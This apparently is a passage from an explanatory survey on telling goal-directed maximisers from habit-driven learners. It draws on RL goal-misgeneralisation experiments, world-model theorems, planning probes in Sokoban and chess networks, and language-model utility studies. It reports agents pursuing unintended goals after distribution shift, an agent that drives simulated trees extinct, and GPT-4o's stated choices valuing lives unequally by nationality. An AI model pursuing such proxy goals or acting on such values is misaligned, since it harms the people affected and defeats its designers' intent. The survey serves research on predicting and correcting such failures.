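The full-battery test resembles outcome devaluation, the test for habits in animals described in the first section. Q-learning shows why the two kinds of learner should respond differently.

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and both the food and the act of pressing have a value of 1. Researchers then pair the food with illness, away from the lever, and the food's value falls to −1. A maximiser predicts that pressing will produce food now worth −1, so it doesn't press. A Q-learner updates its stored value for pressing only after a press, so that value is still 1 and it presses when it next sees the lever.

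The first few presses are the most informative because, if pressing still produced the food, the Q-learner would soon correct itself. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, its estimated value for pressing would fall to 0.8 after one press and below zero after seven. Experimenters therefore usually withhold the food during the test, so that the animal can't learn from tasting it again.

But an animal that keeps pressing the lever may not be acting from habit. The door maximiser also makes its usual trip with a full battery, because charge was never its goal. Similarly, a change in the food would not affect a rat that pressed the lever for the sound it makes. To rule out other goals like these, researchers also need to change what the action causes, as the locked gate does.

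### Defining agents by how they adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments of this kind to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock may be the right shape to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent by this definition because its shape would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. Its chances of getting the cheese are

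right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, these numbers swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice now sets off to the left, while a mouse that has only learned to go right still sets off to the right.

Kenton and colleagues also give a test for whether an agent values something for its own sake. Suppose experimenters hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, and then change the ice again. A mouse that cares only about cheese no longer has a reason to respond to the ice, while one that likes being on the right still does. Similarly, if staff replace the robot's battery at random times, wherever it is, driving has no effect on charge. The charge maximiser no longer has a reason to go round a locked gate, but the door maximiser still does.

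Whether something is an agent under this definition depends on what counts as part of the system. If a heater starts to cool the room instead of warming it, the thermostat keeps operating as before, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about this change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning and conclude that the training process is an agent but a frozen policy generally isn't, because most policies would change only if retrained. The route follower fits this description, since retraining it with the gate locked would teach it to use the canteen. The charge maximiser goes round the gate without retraining, so it would count as an agent even with frozen weights, provided it can observe the change.

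### What adapting to many changes requires

A system that responds well to many different changes needs information about how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that such a system must have learned an approximate causal model, which specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. The theorem has four main conditions:

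- The agent's decision has no effect on the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Predicting a disease from symptoms meets this condition, but driving a robot doesn't.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities.
- The agent does nearly as well as possible after every change in a large set. The set includes fixing or altering any variable, and choosing at random among such changes.
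- The agent knows which change has occurred.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent's decision switches. The walker from the first section shows how this works. With the original utilities, the walker should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 0.5, and the natural chance is 0.6. Suppose a machine guarantees dry weather with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone, and the walker knows q. The chance of rain is then 0.6(1 − q), and the walker stops taking the umbrella once q exceeds 1/6. An observer who knows the utilities but not the climate can work backwards from this switch:

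natural chance of rain = 0.5/(1 − 1/6) = 0.6.

If the walker's choices can be up to 0.5 worse than the best, it could switch at any q from 1/12 to 1/4, and the observer's estimate would be between 0.55 and 0.67. In general, Richens and Everitt proved that when the agent's regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. Weak causal links may be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

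The model has to be causal because correlations can stop holding when the environment changes. A barometer falls before rain, so a walker could do well for years by taking an umbrella whenever it is low. This rule fails once a child starts playing with the barometer. To respond correctly to both the child and a change of climate, the walker must know that the weather moves the barometer and not the other way round. A record of past readings and weather doesn't establish that on its own.

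*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 result to sequences of decisions in which actions do affect the environment.

### What pursuing many goals requires

*General agents contain world models* proves a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. It also assumes that the agent can see the state, has at least two actions and never acts at random. The agent is given goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least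 (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. The theorem shows that an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition probability of 0.5, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, this is

√( 0.5 / (50 × 0.9) ) = √(0.5/45) ≈ 0.105.

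The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two predictions. Suppose a push opens a swing door with probability 0.5. The robot can signal left and then try to make the door open at most k times in 25 pushes, or signal right and try to make it open more than k times. This goal has depth 51, because each push takes two steps (the push and its required result) and the signal takes one. When k is 11, the left option succeeds with probability 0.345 and the right option with probability 0.655, so a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must signal right. When k is 13, the probabilities swap and it must signal left. Because the switch happens near half of 25, the observer can infer that the door opens about half the time.

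| Transition probability | Depth | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0.1 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 451 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.021 |

Even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But that model may contain very little information about rare events. In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability.

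In the accompanying experiment, agents learned to act in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They all failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Their choices still revealed the transition probabilities with a low average error, and this error shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

### Agents with only immediate goals

A second theorem in the same paper shows that an agent can be perfect at immediate goals without encoding a world model. Suppose a robot must get a door open with its next action. Pushing the door works with probability 0.95 and pressing a button works with probability 0.7, so it pushes. It would also push if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Its choice shows which action is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. The theorem proves that if an agent is optimal only at immediate goals, no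 procedure can extract an informative estimate of the transition probabilities from its choices.

Longer goals reveal more because they let the observer compare an uncertain event with a count, as in the 25 pushes. An agent that does well only at immediate goals might still have a world model, but it doesn't need one to do well at them.

### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem excludes agents that act at random and environments that agents can't fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions for failure rates below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options reveals nothing through its choices, yet always achieves at least half the best chance of success.

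The guarantee is weaker for agents that act at random. With the same probability, depth and failure rate as before, the largest possible error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19. Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough to recover the model from an agent that doesn't act at random, if its failure rate is below one half. The error then shrinks faster as depth increases.

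The result for hidden states is less informative than it sounds. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The agent also faces no penalty for taking a long time, so after its first choice it can succeed by moving at random. Cifuentes points out that a time penalty might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment.

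### Why a world model does not reveal a goal

The charge maximiser and the door maximiser could have the same world model. Both need to represent where the corridor leads, how often it is clear, and where the charger and the door are. Researchers who found that the robot had an accurate internal map of the building would still not know which maximiser it was.

The 2025 theorem can't be used to settle this question, because its proof takes an agent's goals as given and uses them, together with its policy, to recover the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the agent's goal, expressed as a reward, from its policy and environment. But the reward is fully determined only if the observer knows the best policy in several environments. For the two maximisers, moving the charger provides the second environment.

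The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. It applies to any policy that does well enough, including a table with a separate rule for every goal and history. The table would contain the information in a world model even though nothing in the system searched through possible actions. The route follower has only one task, so neither theorem implies that it has a world model.

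### Maximisers with mistaken beliefs

So far, the maximisers have known about each change. If a charge maximiser doesn't know that its charger has moved, it drives to the blue door, just as the route follower does. The two differ only after they arrive, when the maximiser sees that the charger is missing and starts to search.

In the household example, a maximising household can behave exactly like the rule-following one, even after the first year. If it mistakes the single payment for a permanent raise, it spends all 100 in the first year and returns to its old level of spending when no more money arrives.

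How quickly a system adapts isn't a reliable guide either. Suppose the robot can't see the gate from the loading bay, and the charge maximiser estimates the corridor's chance of being clear from its record, which is 95 clear trips out of 100. The canteen works with probability 0.7. After the owner locks the gate for good, the maximiser keeps trying the corridor until its estimate falls below 0.7, which takes 36 blocked trips (95/136 ≈ 0.699). A Q-learning robot with stored values of 0.95 and 0.7, a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting switches to the canteen after 3. The rule follower adapts faster here because the maximiser's estimate wrongly treats the corridor's chance of being clear as constant.

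Information that arrives without any reward is a better test. If the owner posts a notice that the corridor is closed, and the robot can read it, the maximiser goes through the canteen on its next trip. The notice doesn't change the Q-learner's stored values, so the Q-learner still has to try the corridor and fail before it changes route, unless it met similar notices in training.

Bellot and colleagues also calculated how far uncertainty about their medical AI's beliefs limits predictions of what it will do. The AI must choose between treatments A and B once its patients start taking a second drug. Outcomes range from 0 to 1, and the table shows how much better than A the AI might expect B to be under different assumptions. The first three rows concern the second drug, and the last concerns a change that nobody has described to the AI.

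| What the observer assumes | Possible advantage of B over A |
|---|---|
| The AI maximises the recorded outcome, and its beliefs match the training data | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The same, but its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| Its beliefs match, but it maximises its own measure of health, which agrees with at least 90% of recorded good outcomes | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The AI knows that something has changed, but not how | −1 to 1 |

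Every range includes both positive and negative values, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues proved that the last row holds for any training data. Observing the AI in more environments can narrow the range when the observer knows what the change is.

### Frozen policies that still adapt

A frozen policy can still adapt through its memory of earlier events. Yamin and colleagues studied an agent that is not told which environment it is in. They proved that if two environments require different actions in the same state, and any nearly optimal policy is likely to reach that state, the agent's memory on reaching it must usually differ between the two environments.

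Suppose the robot works in two buildings that look the same from the junction. In one, the corridor is worth 0.95 and the canteen 0.7. In the other, a gate blocks the corridor, so the corridor is worth 0 and the canteen still 0.7. A wrong turn costs at least 0.25. If the robot's average loss is at most 0.02 in each building, it can take the wrong turn on at most 0.02/0.25 = 8% of its visits. Its action depends only on its memory and its goal, so the memory has to carry the difference. Ignoring discounting, the theorem implies that the distributions of memory contents in the two buildings differ by at least

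1 − 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.84

on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Someone who saw the memory could therefore identify the building correctly at least 92% of the time, if the two were equally likely.

A single remembered fact, such as "the gate is locked", would be enough for this. A maximiser could use that fact to recalculate its route, and a rule follower could use it to trigger a different rule. Yamin and colleagues show that the effects of actions can be recovered from the memory only if the memory also supports accurate value estimates for a wide range of test goals.

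Training can even produce a frozen policy that follows a learning rule. Suppose a robot trains in buildings where a blocked route stays blocked. It could learn to repeat whichever route worked last time and switch after a failure. Once deployed, it would adapt after a single blocked trip without changing its weights or representing charge.

The learning rule itself is still fixed. Suppose the owner opens only the corridor on odd-numbered trips and only the canteen on even-numbered trips. The robot takes the corridor on the first trip and succeeds, so it repeats that choice on the second and fails. It switches to the canteen for the third trip, when only the corridor is open, and back to the corridor for the fourth, when only the canteen is open. It fails on every trip after the first. A maximiser that could recognise the pattern would soon succeed every time.

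A test's result can depend on whether the tester clears the robot's memory between trips. If the gate is permanently locked and out of sight, the robot runs into it on every trip if its memory is cleared, but only once if its memory is kept. A maximiser with an empty memory would also run into the gate every time, because it can't observe any difference between the new building and the old one. To find out whether a frozen policy is a maximiser or a rule follower, the tester needs to introduce a kind of change that never occurred in training, make it visible before the robot chooses, and record the robot's first choice.

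## Tests of reinforcement-learning agents outside their training conditions

If the owner moves the delivery robot's charger, the robot's next trip shows whether it heads for the charger or the charger's usual place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports this kind of test on agents that play video games.

### Moving the coin

One of the games was CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. After training, the researchers placed it at random. The agents still avoided the hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

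An agent that ignores the coin will often collect it by accident, because the coin lies on its route. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate is little evidence that it had learned to seek coins.

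A little variety in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test. Without that variety, three other games produced similar failures:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
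| Maze with coloured objects | The reward is at a yellow line | The maze holds a yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 cases) |
| Keys and chests | Chests outnumber keys two to one, and only opening a chest earns reward | Keys outnumber chests two to one | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

### A wrong goal or a learned habit?

These agents may all have been pursuing the wrong goal, or some may only have been following a habit. For example, a CoinRun agent can succeed in training by moving right and jumping over obstacles.

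In a further test, Langosco and colleagues studied agents with two parts that learned together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood just to the left of the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. An actor seeking the position the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The result is evidence against a goal of reaching the wall, and a habit of moving right explains it at least as well as a goal of being as far right as possible.

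Habit is a less natural explanation for the agent that went to the corner of the maze. The mazes were randomly generated, with a single route between any two points, so the way to the corner often led away from it at first. An agent that always moved up or right would get stuck in dead ends. Training on many mazes could still have produced rules that link patterns of walls to moves, but these rules would have to produce routes through mazes the agent had never seen.

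The top right corner of the game screen displays the keys a player already holds, and the key-collecting agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. A learned response to the sight of a key explains this behaviour better than a goal of owning keys does.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to separate the two explanations. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were optimising some reward with how probable it would be under some fixed policy. In a small grid, the method gave a path to the goal's old position a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the method doesn't settle the question for the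 CoinRun agents.

### An agent that could see its mistake

The game-playing agents had no memory of earlier steps, so a missing reward could not change what they did next. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues studied an agent that had a memory and could see its past rewards. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared.

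The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and collected so many penalties that it scored far worse than an agent acting at random. A reward maximiser would have noticed the first penalties and started to explore. But following the expert had never led to a wrong sphere in training, so nothing had reinforced abandoning the expert. The agent still steered past obstacles, which shows that it had not lost its abilities. By contrast, when the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent.

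Under Shah and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system could do the intended task in a new situation, perhaps after brief further training, but its behaviour fits some other task instead. The definition doesn't assume that the system represents a goal, so both rule followers and maximisers can meet it. One of their examples is Gopher, a language model that received ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for two unknown values before doing a sum. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?" The researchers describe its goal as asking at least one question, but its behaviour fits the rule "ask, then answer" equally well.

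Another of their agents earned a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 each time a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which earned no reward but destroyed a monster on contact. One version trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Versions trained in episodes of 100 or 200 steps had experienced situations without monsters, and in those situations they collected shields only about as often as a random agent. The first version resembles an extensively trained animal that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Either a habit of collecting shields or a learned liking for them would produce this behaviour.

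Learning during use can correct such mistakes if the environment can recover from them. In a third experiment, an agent that never stopped learning earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them remained. As it became better at chopping, it cut down nearly everything, earned almost no reward for a long period, and eventually learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct, and later feedback could not bring them back.

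### Choices between 276 pairs of objects

Each of these experiments tests one or two contrasts, which is too few to show whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested many more. They trained agents in small random mazes, each containing one goal object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. They trained twelve agents, each on a different object, and then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced 96 more.

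The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 24 test objects included a colour and two shapes that no training goal had. The researchers tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs. Training had never required the agents to choose between two objects.

Brown and Young call an agent's preferences coherent if one score per object accounts for them:

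P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, A's score is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's. A's score is then 2 above C's, so the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. If it usually chose C over A instead, no scores would fit its choices.

To test for coherence, the researchers fitted scores to three-quarters of an agent's object pairs and used them to predict the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with an average of 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the agents' choices were close to transitive, but it doesn't test the other axioms of expected utility, because the agents never chose between lotteries.

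The scores also reflected what each agent had trained on. Three patterns stood out:

- **Some features counted for more than others.** Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained on a red diamond cared more about red than about diamonds.
- **Earlier goals persisted.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.
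- **Old values blocked new ones.** When an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, it valued red more but learned much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and the model agent reaches a lone object with probability e^v / (1 + e^v). Training raises this probability by gradient ascent, adjusting only ten hidden numbers, whereas the real network has 4.8 million weights. A bonus for randomness, with strength τ, keeps the probability below 1. When the agent trains with a single object, learning stops at v = 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so v stops at 1.43 and the model agent reaches its goal 81% of the time.

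Training on one goal also changes the values of other features. For any feature f,

change in f's value = (1/τ − v) × K(f, goal) / K(goal, goal),

where v is the goal's value before training, and K adds up the similarities between the features of two things. Brown and Young estimated these similarities from the agents' choices. For a red cross, K(goal, goal) is 12.57, to which crosses contribute 8.47 and red contributes 4.10. Before training, the red cross has a value of −1.38, so training must add 2.82. Crosses gain 2.82 × 8.47/12.57 = 1.90, and red gains only 0.92.

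Applying the same formula to other training histories gives these values:

| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond only | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 |

In the third row, red already has a positive value when training on the red cross begins. The value of the red cross therefore has to rise less than it would in an untrained agent, and part of that rise goes to red, so the value of crosses reaches only 0.28. The old goal, the red diamond, still has a total value of 1.86, compared with 1.43 for the red cross. If both were present, the model agent would choose the diamond in 61% of the episodes in which it reached either.

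Brown and Young measured how far such predictions were from the real agents' choices. They fitted the model to 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with distractor objects in the maze.

| Method of prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Treat all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 |
| Use only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
| Use all stages but ignore their order | 0.153 |
| Use the full model | 0.151 |
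| Fit a value for each feature directly to each agent's choices | 0.125 |
| Fit a value for each object directly to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

The last two methods require the agent's test results, whereas the others require only its training history. The full model predicted the more popular object in 87.71% of pairs that weren't near-ties, or 79.03% after episodes in which the agent reached neither object were excluded. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its average error rose only slightly, to 0.153, on held-out training histories. A version fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the choices of agents with two goals much better than chance. The order of training can greatly affect a particular agent, as the table of values shows, but it explained little of the variation across all 298 agents.

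These results support both models of choice. An observer could describe each agent, from the test results alone, as a noisy maximiser with a fixed utility for each object. Another could derive similar numbers from the training history alone by treating them as the product of reinforcement. The two sets of numbers had a rank correlation of 0.79. The utilities describe each agent as if it were maximising them, and the learning model explains where they came from.

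An agent can choose coherently without comparing outcomes, like the shopping program that passes Afriat's test. If each feature of an object attracts the agent with a fixed strength, the object's total attraction works as a score. Every training maze had a different layout, so the agents' skill at finding ways round walls doesn't show that they plan for new obstacles either.

The study used one type of network, one training algorithm and one training run for each history. The importance of shape may be a feature of image-processing networks of this kind, which other researchers have found to favour shape over colour.

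### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

The CoinRun agents improved when a few training levels placed the coin away from the end. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked how training could use such levels most effectively when they are rare. They measured regret in each level as the difference between the agent's reward and that of the best policy for that level.

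Suppose a mouse can earn a reward between 0 and 1 in each level by finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 1 in each of the other levels, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce a mouse that always goes to the corner.

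Minimax-regret training instead evaluates an agent on the mixture of levels where its regret is highest. If an adversary chooses only levels where the cheese is not in the corner, the corner-seeking mouse's regret may be as high as 1. A mouse that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret in every level. If its highest regret is within 0.02 of that ideal, its regret is at most 0.02 in every level and in any mixture of levels it meets later.

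Practical methods only approximate this. One stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and repeatedly trains the agent on them. A more flexible method also makes altered copies of these levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both with ordinary training in three grid games. In one game, the cheese was usually in a corner, and ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. In another game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training needed only about 1%, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun isn't a general threshold.

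The regret-based methods depend on good estimates of regret. When the more flexible method had the exact best score for each level, it avoided most misgeneralisation in all three games, even when as few as one level in 100,000 separated the goals. Without those scores, it had to use the best result the agent had ever achieved in a level. This failed in a version of keys and chests, where the method did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely achieved a high score by chance when chests were scarce, so the method underestimated its regret in the levels that separated the goals.

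Both methods also need a way to find the revealing levels. If none occurs at the start, the first method can never store one, and the second works only if its alterations can create one. The designers must be able to reward the intended behaviour correctly in those levels.

### Plans that cause actions

Other researchers have looked inside networks for signs of planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers had given it no world model or planning procedure.

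The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would step onto it, from which direction it would next do so, and which way it would next push a box off it. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as they would if the network were improving a plan.

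Bush and colleagues altered these plans to test whether they cause the agent's actions. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then changed the network's activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and the start of the long route as the agent's next direction. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size to the network's activity in random directions.

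| Layer altered | Agent takes the long route | Same, random change | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent still solved these levels, so the intervention redirected it without destroying its ability to play. Changing the represented plan changed the agent's route as predicted, so the plan helps cause its actions.

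The network's planning still differs from textbook maximisation. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found that altering a network's plan alters its actions, but concluded that the network refines a single plan rather than generating several and selecting the one with the highest predicted value. The network may use some other measure of quality to refine its plan. Its behaviour may therefore be hard to predict when a puzzle's best plan is very different from the first one it forms.

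### A chess network that overrides its own solution

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose neural network proposes moves, normally to guide a separate search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested whether the network also looks ahead by itself. The researchers replaced the network's activity on one square with its activity from a slightly different board position. This affected the network's choice of move unusually strongly when the square was the destination of the third move in the best line, the player's next move after the opponent's reply. The network was therefore choosing its current move partly from information about a future one.

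Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network's look-ahead doesn't always determine its final move. They worked out which move the network would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer would have chosen the winning move, but the final output was a different one. They collected 8,648 such positions, along with 23,601 that the network solved. Look-ahead was still working in the positions the network got wrong, since the later moves of the winning line remained in its activity and still influenced its output.

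The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these positions, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. The later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers altered the network's activity to counteract this preference, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of the positions. A general rule favouring safety, which presumably works well in most games, had overridden a correct calculation.

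The network also outputs an estimate of the chance of winning. In 97.0% of these positions, the estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. An agent that maximised its own estimates would have played the winning move. The CoinRun agents also acted against their critic's estimates when they ran through the wall to which it assigned the highest value. Finding an accurate evaluation or a plan inside a network is therefore not enough to predict its action without an intervention that shows which of them controls the output in the situation of interest.

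### Learning agents in a changing economy

Companies that use learning algorithms to set prices face distribution shift whenever a new competitor arrives. Suppose two shops each charge a high or a low price every week. Each earns 10 if both charge the high price and 6 if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the cheaper shop earns 14 and the other earns 2. One shop's algorithm has learned to copy its rival's price from the previous week. Its rival always charged the high price, so both shops earned 10 every week.

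A new rival then replaces the old one. It also copies the other shop's last price, but opens with a low one. In the first week, the established shop charges the high price and earns 2. In the second, it copies the newcomer's low price while the newcomer copies its high one, and the established shop earns 14. The two shops keep alternating, and each averages 8. A patient maximiser that could predict the newcomer's responses would charge the high price again in the second week, and both shops would earn 10 from then on. High prices in training therefore don't show that an algorithm can re-establish them with a different rival.

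*Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?* (Shi, 2025) simulates a household that learns by reinforcement in a model economy. The household decides how much of its goods to store and how much money to hold. Money makes purchases cheaper but loses value when prices rise. The money supply stays constant for about 27 simulated years and then, without warning, starts to grow by 1% a day. The household keeps learning for about 60 more years. Shi then switches off its learning and random exploration to see what it has learned.

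A household with rational expectations would cut its money holdings by about 90% under the new policy. After decades of experience, the learning household had cut them by 22% or 25%, depending on how much it explored, which was still far from the best response. Its consumption hardly changed.

The reward signal helps to explain this. The household's reward is the logarithm of its consumption, and the best possible consumption falls only from 1.326 to 1.322 under the new policy, so the corresponding rewards differ by just 0.003. Shi found that the household struggles to detect a change when rewards under the two policies are similar, and chose the unrealistically high growth rate of 1% a day to make the difference clearer. A maximiser that knew the new policy could calculate the right amount of money to hold even if the gain from adjusting were tiny, but a reinforcement learner has to detect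 that gain among random variations in its rewards, so it may adapt very slowly to changes that reduce its reward only slightly.

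## Tests of language models: stated choices and actual behaviour

Brown and Young had to put two objects in a maze and watch the agent to find out which it preferred. With a language model, researchers can describe two outcomes and ask which it prefers. They can easily collect enough choices this way to fit a utility function, but the outcomes are hypothetical and the answers have no consequences. The fitted function helps predict the model's behaviour only if it also fits what the model does in other tasks.

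### From pairwise choices to utilities

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports stated choices from 23 language models. Each prompt described two outcomes from a set of 500, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each one.

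They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Suppose every variance is ½, so that the denominator is 1. If a language model picks x over y 84% of the time, x's mean is 1 higher than y's. If it picks y over z 69% of the time, y's mean is 0.5 higher than z's. The fit then predicts that the model will pick x over z 93% of the time, because Φ(1.5) = 0.93.

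In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better in larger models. This is good evidence of transitivity but weaker evidence of completeness, because the prompt forces an answer. The robot with incomplete preferences over parcels and cleaning would also have to pick a letter if given this prompt. Researchers could test for incompleteness by improving one option slightly and checking whether the choice changes. In a study of 24 models, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that the match between stated preferences and choices in context depends on how researchers elicit them.

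Expected utility also restricts choices between lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, this lottery should have a utility of 0.5. The average discrepancy shrank as models grew, even when the model had to infer the probabilities, as with the result of an election. The fitting procedure does not guarantee this, because the Thurstonian fit measures the size of a utility difference by how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern measure it by lotteries, and the two measures could have differed.

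In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore often predicted answers to a different form of question, but there were many exceptions, and the choices were hypothetical.

Some of the fitted values would be alarming if a system acted on them. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan.

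### Reasoning and the axioms

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models' compliance with all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models complied more often when they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. Tak and colleagues considered models that did not write out these steps too inconsistent for economic analysis.

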